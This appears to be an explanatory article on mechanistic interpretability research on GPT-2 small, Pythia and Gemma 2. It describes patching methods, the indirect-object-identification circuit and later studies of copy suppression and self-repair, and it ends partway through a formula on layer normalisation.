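# Interpretability research on GPT-2 small, Pythia and other old open language models

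## Old open models and the dispute over what studying them shows

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, measure and alter the quantities inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. This work is needed because nobody writes the algorithm that the network carries out. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting algorithm.

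Since 2022, much of this research has been on a few small language models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019; Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023; and Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024. Researchers still study all three, although newer models have long been more capable. It is still disputed whether this work leads to an understanding of language models or only to a collection of small mechanisms.

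### The three model families

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. When it announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, along with a paper and code for generating text. It held back the larger models, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI released the medium model in May and the large one in August. The last and biggest, which researchers now call GPT-2 XL, followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

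OpenAI published only a subset of WebText, the dataset GPT-2 was trained on. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) write that they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile, and removed Wikipedia. Their paper gives the two smallest models 117 and 345 million parameters (weights), but OpenAI later corrected those counts to 124 and 355 million.

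Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia models for scientific study and put consistency ahead of performance (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a second set of the same sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version of the data processed it in the same order. For each of the sixteen models, the group published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, whereas GPT-2 comes with only the final checkpoint for each model. They also published a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a model processed at each step. They used separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens because earlier work suggested that this would make interpretability research easier.

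Gemma 2 is closer to a commercial product. Google released the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models on 27 June 2024, in a post that LatestLY (2024) reprinted. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced the 2-billion model on 31 July in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the largest model from scratch and the other two by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to every possible next word, rather than learning only which word came next. Google also fine-tuned versions to follow instructions. Its report describes the training data only in outline, as web documents, code and science articles. A companion release helped draw interpretability researchers to the family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), also of 31 July, announced an open suite of sparse autoencoders,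 small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable parts.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Layers | Width | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 40 GB |
| GPT-2 medium | May 2019 | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 40 GB |
| GPT-2 large | August 2019 | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 40 GB |
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 40 GB |
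| Pythia (eight sizes) | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 6 to 36 | 512 to 5,120 | 300 billion tokens |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 | 2 trillion tokens |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 9.2 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 8 trillion tokens |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27.2 billion | 46 | 4,608 | 13 trillion tokens |

Frontier models in late 2026 can work on programming and research tasks for hours, whereas OpenAI reported that the full GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

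Researchers keep using the old models for practical reasons. The experiments require recording a model's internal activity and overwriting parts of it, and the companies that sell frontier models through a web interface rarely allow outsiders to do either. GPT-2 small is also small enough for a laptop to run thousands of experiments on it, since its weights take up about half a gigabyte (124 million numbers of four bytes each). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list computing power, researchers' time and slow iteration among the main burdens of mechanistic work. A small model reduces all three, and shared tools such as Gemma Scope and Pythia's data loader reduce them further.

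Researchers can also build on earlier results because GPT-2 small's weights no longer change. A component that one team described in 2022 has exactly the same weights when another team tests it in 2026, so the second team can start from the first team's findings or overturn them. If a developer keeps updating a system, an evaluation of it describes an earlier snapshot, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers also still publish new work on GPT-2. The *‘GPT-2’ directory* on gwern.net lists several papers from 2025, including one on the subnetworks that map a word to its likely successor.

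### How a transformer computes a prediction

All three families are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. In GPT-2 small the stream is 768 numbers wide. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If $h_0$ stands for the starting vectors, the stream after $L$ layers is

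$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. Nothing overwrites the stream; components only add to it.

The first part of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. A head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a separate "key" vector from each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the current position. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information about that token to the current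 position.

The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of its output vector the neuron adds to the stream. Barez and colleagues write that heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

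After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Many studies of these models measure the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus that of a particular wrong token.

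Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the logit difference into contributions from each head and each MLP layer. The exception is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can be treated as roughly constant for a given input. But this split captures only what a component adds directly. A head in layer 3 may matter mostly because a head in layer 9 uses its output, and researchers have to intervene in the computation to find that out.

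### Ablation and activation patching

The two standard interventions are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and records how much worse the model does. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other.

In an invented example, the prompt "The capital of France is" should lead to "Paris", and "The capital of Italy is" should lead to "Rome". The logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

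| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt, unaltered | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Italy prompt, unaltered | 10.0 | 13.0 | −3.0 |
| Italy prompt, head A patched from the France run | 12.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Italy prompt, head B patched from the France run | 10.1 | 13.0 | −2.9 |
| France prompt, head A ablated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The two unaltered runs are 7 points apart. Copying head A's output from the France run into the Italy run moves the difference from −3.0 to 0.5, half of that distance. "Rome" goes from being 20 times as likely as "Paris" to being slightly less likely. Doing the same with head B moves the difference by only 0.1, so head B evidently contributes almost nothing. Head A therefore carries a good part of the information about which country is in question, at least for this pair of prompts.

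Ablation is a broader test than patching because it removes everything a head contributes. Zeroing head A's output reduces the difference on the France prompt from 4.0 to 1.5, but some of that drop may be damage, since zeroing a head can leave the residual stream in a state that never occurred in training. Patching avoids much of this problem by inserting an output that the model actually produced. It also isolates the effect of what differs between the two prompts, which here is the country, so the choice of the second prompt determines what a patching experiment can find.

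Researchers repeat such tests over many components and prompts to assemble a circuit. This is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that they claim carries out a given behaviour.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interventions show that a component matters, but explaining what it does would be easier if each component had only one job. Single neurons are mostly polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues say attention heads have the same problem, and conclude that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components.

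The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to store. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, so that the first feature activates the neurons as (1, 0), the second as (−0.5, 0.87) and the third as (−0.5, −0.87). Neuron 1 then changes with all three features and looks polysemantic. If only one feature is present at a time, the rest of the network can still identify it, because the activations score 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along the other two. Errors can occur when several features are present together.

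Representing more features than there are dimensions causes less interference as the number of dimensions grows. In 768 dimensions, two directions picked at random are very nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04), so there is room for far more than 768 features with little interference.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They argue that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing 2024 work in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The idea has nevertheless shaped the field's methods. If the meaningful units are directions, researchers have to find those directions first, and sparse autoencoders are the main tool for doing so.

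### Two readings of the record

Researchers have now applied these methods to the same few models for more than four years, and the results can be interpreted in two ways. One view is that studying the same models keeps producing insight: each study corrects or extends the last, tools improve because everyone can test them on familiar models, and with enough time people could come to understand a whole model. The other is that the insight is limited to shallow mechanisms, meaning computations with few steps, such as copying, matching or comparing tokens, that serve one narrow prediction. More years on GPT-2 would then produce little besides more such mechanisms. The disagreement bears on whether a pause in frontier AI development would let alignment research catch up.

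Sharkey and colleagues define "understanding" as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Few results on any model fully meet this standard, so it helps to divide it into five questions to ask about each piece of evidence.

1. How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? A circuit can be real and still be one of several pathways that jointly produce an output. The usual measure is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task.

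2. Does the explanation hold off the original prompts? Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of prompts, often built from a template, and then look for the components that matter on that set. A reworded prompt may call on different ones.

3. How many steps does the mechanism have? Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to analyse. The models also set a limit of their own. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part, so no more than 24 such operations can follow one another before it produces a token. Shallow findings may therefore reflect a shallow model as much as a weak method.

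4. Does it let anyone predict or change the model's behaviour better than simpler methods do? The simpler methods include prompting, further training, and probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues note that many studies take it for granted that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

5. Does it carry over to other models? The three families already differ in design. In Pythia the attention and MLP parts of a layer work side by side on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP part receives what the heads have just added. In Gemma 2 every other layer restricts attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

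If the first reading is right, later studies of the same model should answer all five questions better than earlier ones did, including the third. If the second reading is right, coverage and precision may well improve for behaviours that researchers have already explained, while the mechanisms stay short and simpler methods work just as well in practice. Barez and colleagues regard the field's present limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That is a judgement about the future, best checked against the record of research on these models.

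## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of the later research on GPT-2 small goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and three colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. To their knowledge, nobody had yet explained a behaviour of a real language model from input to output in such detail.

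### The prompts and the score

The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names from a list of 100 English first names, and random places and objects from a hand-made list of 20. Every word was a single token, so sentences from the same template lined up position by position. Each template had two versions, one with the indirect object named first and one with it named second. In 13 templates, one person gives something to another, and in the other two, one person says something to another after an argument.

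Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name's average probability was 49%, and about half of the probability went to tokens other than the two names. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

The researchers chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They set out to show that a group of attention heads carries out these steps.

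To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as the IOI sentences but no repeated name, so the average keeps the grammatical information and loses the repetition needed to solve the task. In an early version of the experiments, the researchers averaged over IOI sentences instead, and ablating the heads that detect repeated names seemed to have little effect. This was because the average still contained the information that some name had occurred twice, though not which one.

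### Path patching

Activation patching shows that a head matters, but it cannot separate what the head adds to the output directly from what it does by way of later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to make that separation. It tests one connection at a time, from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver is either the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

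1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save every head's output again.
3. Run it on the original prompt, but replace the sending head's output with the one from step 2 and hold every other head's output at its value from step 1. The change can now reach the receiver only without passing through another head. Save the value that the receiver would have taken.
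4. Run it on the original prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the connection matters.

The researchers averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Because the MLP layers recompute their outputs in step 3, a "direct" connection can still run through MLP layers.

Suppose the sending head is head 6 in layer 8 and the receiver is the query of head 9 in layer 9. If the logit difference falls sharply in step 4, the earlier head's output must affect where the later head attends. If the difference hardly changes, the earlier head may still matter through another route. By repeating the test for every possible sending head, the researchers could find which heads fed into a component they already understood, and then which heads fed into those.

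### Working backwards from the output

They began with the final residual stream as the receiver and tested every head at the last token of the prompt, "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. (In this notation the layer comes first and the head second, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in the tenth of the model's twelve layers.)

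Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. They gave the indirect object 59% of their attention weight on average, and the more weight they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated what each would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

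Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work like the name movers, except that they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss when those predictions are wrong. Later work on copy suppression studied these two heads.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The name movers' values simply copy the name, and their keys at "Mary" were unlikely to explain this, because that token comes before any name has been repeated. The researchers therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at the final "to", and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The researchers named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands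 for the subject of the sentence.

These four heads mostly attend to the second "John". They could be passing on the name itself, so that the name movers avoid any "John", or the position of the first "John", so that the name movers avoid that position whichever name is there. To separate the two, the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. Some altered sentences had different names in the same places, some swapped the places of the two names, and some did both. The average logit differences were as follows.

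| Name information | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. Inverting the name alone roughly halved the logit difference but left it positive. A simple sum fits all six results, with a mean error of 7% of the original difference:

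$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is inverted. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Position has more than twice the weight of the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a later paper on patching, describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to whichever name came first, or second, in the opening clause.

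The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from somewhere else. Path patching into their values found four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and the researchers named them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They behave like induction heads, which other researchers had already described. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and another round of patching found two of these, 2.2 and 4.11. Three weaker heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the S-inhibition heads through their keys. The researchers called them "fuzzy" because their attention spreads over several tokens.

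Another patching experiment confirmed that the S-inhibition heads get position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers altered only the position information in the output of those source heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that fall.

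Most of these early heads show the same attention patterns outside the IOI templates. When the model was given 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, a sequence with no grammar and hardly any names, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores of all heads for attending to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. Head 0.10 did not stand out. So most of these heads do general work that the model also uses for the IOI task.

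The researchers discovered the last class of heads unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and heads that had contributed little before now did the copying. Among the heads not already in another class, the researchers called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off that they admitted was arbitrary. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary. Head 11.2, for example, attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary" and copies it. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this. Researchers later returned to the question in experiments on self-repair.

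Which attention heads count as part of the circuit is a matter of judgement, at least for the marginal ones. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* in the ICLR conference listing still gives 28 heads instead of 26.

### The example sentence from start to finish

The researchers found the heads in reverse order. The table lists them in roughly the order in which the model uses them.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attend to | Effect |
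|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | mark the repetition and where the first copy is |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | mark the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
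| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | various names | mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The prompt has 14 tokens. "Mary" is the second, "John" the fourth and again the tenth, and the final "to" is the fourteenth.

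At "went", the fifth token, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token and add information about "John" to the residual stream. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads instead attend to "went", because their query for "John" matches the information there. In ordinary text, an induction head would use this match to predict that "went" will come next, but this circuit uses the match's location. Both types of head write a pointer to the first "John" into the residual stream at the second one.

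The S-inhibition heads' pointer is probably a distance, in this case six tokens back. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a longer opening but the same gap between the two copies of the subject's name, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after). They did not work out how the heads encode the distance.

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer from there, along with some information about the name. The name movers use both in their queries, so they attend less to either copy of "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy into the output. The negative name movers then undo part of the resulting increase in the logit for "Mary".

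The longest chain in this account has four attention heads, for example 4.11, 5.5, 8.6 and 9.9. Each head either matches tokens or copies information from one position to another. The mechanism is more elaborate than a lookup of which words tend to follow which, and its use of a pointer in place of the name itself was a real discovery, but it is still shallow in the sense of the previous section.

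### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three tests for their account of the circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the intact model, 3.56.

For **faithfulness**, the gap between the two should be small:

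$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The researchers measured a difference of 0.46 between the model's $F$ and the circuit's, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's performance. $F$ is an average over many sentences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a good score does not guarantee that the circuit and the model agree on any particular sentence.

A circuit can also be faithful and leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical pathways and needs only one of them. Either pathway would pass the test alone, although the model uses both. **Completeness** deals with this case. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model about equally, so the following should always be small (the backslash means "without"):

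$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The researchers first tried removing random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and the gaps between the circuit and the model were small. They then used a greedy search, which builds a subset one head at a time by adding the head whose removal changes the result most. This search found combinations whose removal made the circuit and the model behave very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One combination consists of two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). The combinations mix heads from different classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing from their account.

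**Minimality** checks for unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Take $v$ to be the duplicate-token head 0.1. For $K$ the researchers used the other two duplicate-token heads, 0.10 and 3.0. With those two removed, the circuit still has a logit difference of 1.90. With 0.1 removed as well, it drops to 0.60:

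$$|0.60 - 1.90| = 1.30$$

That is 37% of 3.56, so head 0.1 clearly contributes. The same calculation for head 3.0 gives 0.45, or 13%. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the two values are 0.45 and 0.41, which differ by about 1% of 3.56. The researchers counted every head as passing, but the test is lenient because a head has to make a difference in only one set $K$, and they chose that set separately for different heads.

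The researchers also compared the circuit with a cruder one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads, which halves the number of heads to 13. The crude circuit's performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the crude circuit was more faithful. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. This comparison may be the most useful result in the validation, because it shows how little we can learn from a faithfulness score alone, since half of the heads in the published circuit do nothing to improve it.

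### Sentences built to mislead the model

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the clause about the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the errors.

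The researchers used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness in the model's behaviour on sentences they hadn't used to find the circuit. They pointed out, though, that anyone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, with enough effort.

The result also counts against the three-step algorithm, taken literally. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to output when both names occur twice, yet it still preferred the right one in about 77% of cases. Evidently the heads adjust how strongly the model favors each name and do not delete any. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages. That pattern does not occur in either set of prompts they analyzed, so their description of the circuit does not cover it.

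### What the explanation leaves out

The circuit's largest omission is the MLP layers. The researchers concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and they left every MLP layer running normally when they tested the circuit. The 87% score therefore measures the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Ablating any one of the other eleven does little, but ablating all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. These eleven layers therefore do something the task needs, which the researchers left to future work to identify.

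Some of the attention heads are also only partly explained. The researchers did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", although the whole account depends on it. They had not examined how the induction heads, which usually predict a token, supply a position instead. They also lacked the time to check the duplicate-token heads' weights, which could have shown how these heads recognise a repetition.

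The design of the experiments also limits what the circuit explains. Every comparison is between two names, and the averages that replace removed heads come from sentences with the same grammar. Those averages preserve whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name after "gave a drink to", so the circuit doesn't account for it. Wang and colleagues explained how the model chooses between two names already in the prompt, for one token, in sentences built from 15 similar templates. They established which heads matter most for that choice, what several of them copy, and how they depend on one another.

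The original study included only a brief look at one other model, GPT-2 medium. It also had a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later repeated the path-patching steps on GPT-2 medium and reported finding the same circuit.

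### The researchers' own lessons

The team acknowledged that they had chosen an easy task. They wanted one with discrete steps because they expected it to produce distinct components that they could find, and they warned that success on it would be little evidence of how hard typical behaviours are to explain. They suspected that language models mostly rely on a great many rules of thumb spread thinly across the network. Even within their 15 templates, the logit difference varied by about 40% from sentence to sentence. They had no good explanation for this, but thought the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

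The researchers were more positive about the method itself. Attention patterns gave them early intuitions about what the heads do. They found interventions very powerful for linking a head to particular facts about the prompt, if they chose the replacement activations carefully. The paper compares the circuit to a model organism, a species that biologists study closely to learn about others.

Redwood Research lost confidence in the approach soon afterwards. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, one of the five who traced the circuit, said that much of his change of mind came in about December 2022, in the middle of a training programme on mechanistic interpretability that Redwood was running. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt said that they had come to feel misled by the literature of the time, which had given them the impression that researchers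 understood models better than they did. He said that when they went through possible uses one by one, they very often found an easier method that didn't involve interpretability.

These are recollections from years later about where Redwood should put its effort. The two men doubted whether detailed explanations of this kind are worth the work when a shallow understanding or a simpler method is enough, but neither disputed that the 26 heads do roughly what the paper claims. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also came to think that it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one without very good benchmarks, and Redwood began to put more effort into finding them.

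## Later experiments on the same circuit

Wang and colleagues left several questions about their circuit open. They could only guess why two of its heads make the right answer less likely, and why the model performs almost as well without its three name movers. They did not know which components were missing from the circuit, and their 13-head version had raised doubts about how much an 87% faithfulness score means. Other researchers have since worked on all of these questions using the same weights. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the IOI circuit the most studied one in the literature on language models. Researchers still use the task, and Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, tested a new steering method on IOI and three other tasks.

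### Copy suppression

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which is an odd thing to find in a circuit that outputs "Mary". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by leaving the IOI prompts behind. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found that it does much the same thing in all kinds of text:

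1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, in this case "war".

In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the logit of a word that other heads predict and that already appears in the text. On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. Copying is often a mistake in ordinary text, but it gives the right answer on these prompts.

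McDougall and colleagues first checked this against the head's behaviour. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the same token was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

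The researchers then used the head's fixed weights to calculate, without any prompts, how it would treat every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the model is predicting a token, that same token is the head's best match in the whole vocabulary 95.7% of the time. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might also score well on the second measure. The researchers therefore repeated that calculation with ordinary token vectors in place of predictions, and the pattern was much weaker.

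Finally, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. From each earlier token they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and they did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

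$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions, and 88.1% on the completions where the head matters most. On this scale, 100% means the predictions are unchanged, and 0% means the stripped-down head does no better than replacing the head's output with its average.

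McDougall and colleagues went further than Wang and colleagues in one respect, by describing head 10.7 across the model's whole range of text rather than on 15 templates. Their account still covers only one of the model's 144 heads, and they could not say exactly when it acts or how strongly. They also did not settle why training produces such a head. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident, and head 10.7 lowers a measure of overconfidence that most heads raise. But McDougall and colleagues warned that this may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

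The name "negative name mover" also turned out to be too narrow. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, induction heads predict that it will continue as before, and head 10.7 suppresses this prediction more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. A head can seem specialized for one task because researchers have only studied it on that task.

### Self-repair

Other heads took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair, and copy suppression accounts for some of it. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing left to suppress, so their effect weakens and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured how the direct contribution of each later head changed after they ablated the name movers, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

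The backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are removed. The researchers stopped later heads from receiving the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", and most of the backup heads behaved much as before. Some other part of the output must control these heads, but the researchers did not identify it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also happens outside IOI. They defined it as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers after the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of training text, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text.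 They repeated the measurement in models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama, and found that self-repair was common for heads in the later layers of all the models.

Self-repair was incomplete and erratic. When a given head was removed, the model might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on the next. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism or simple rule was likely to explain this.

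One cause they did find is layer normalisation, which circuit researchers often treat as constant. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

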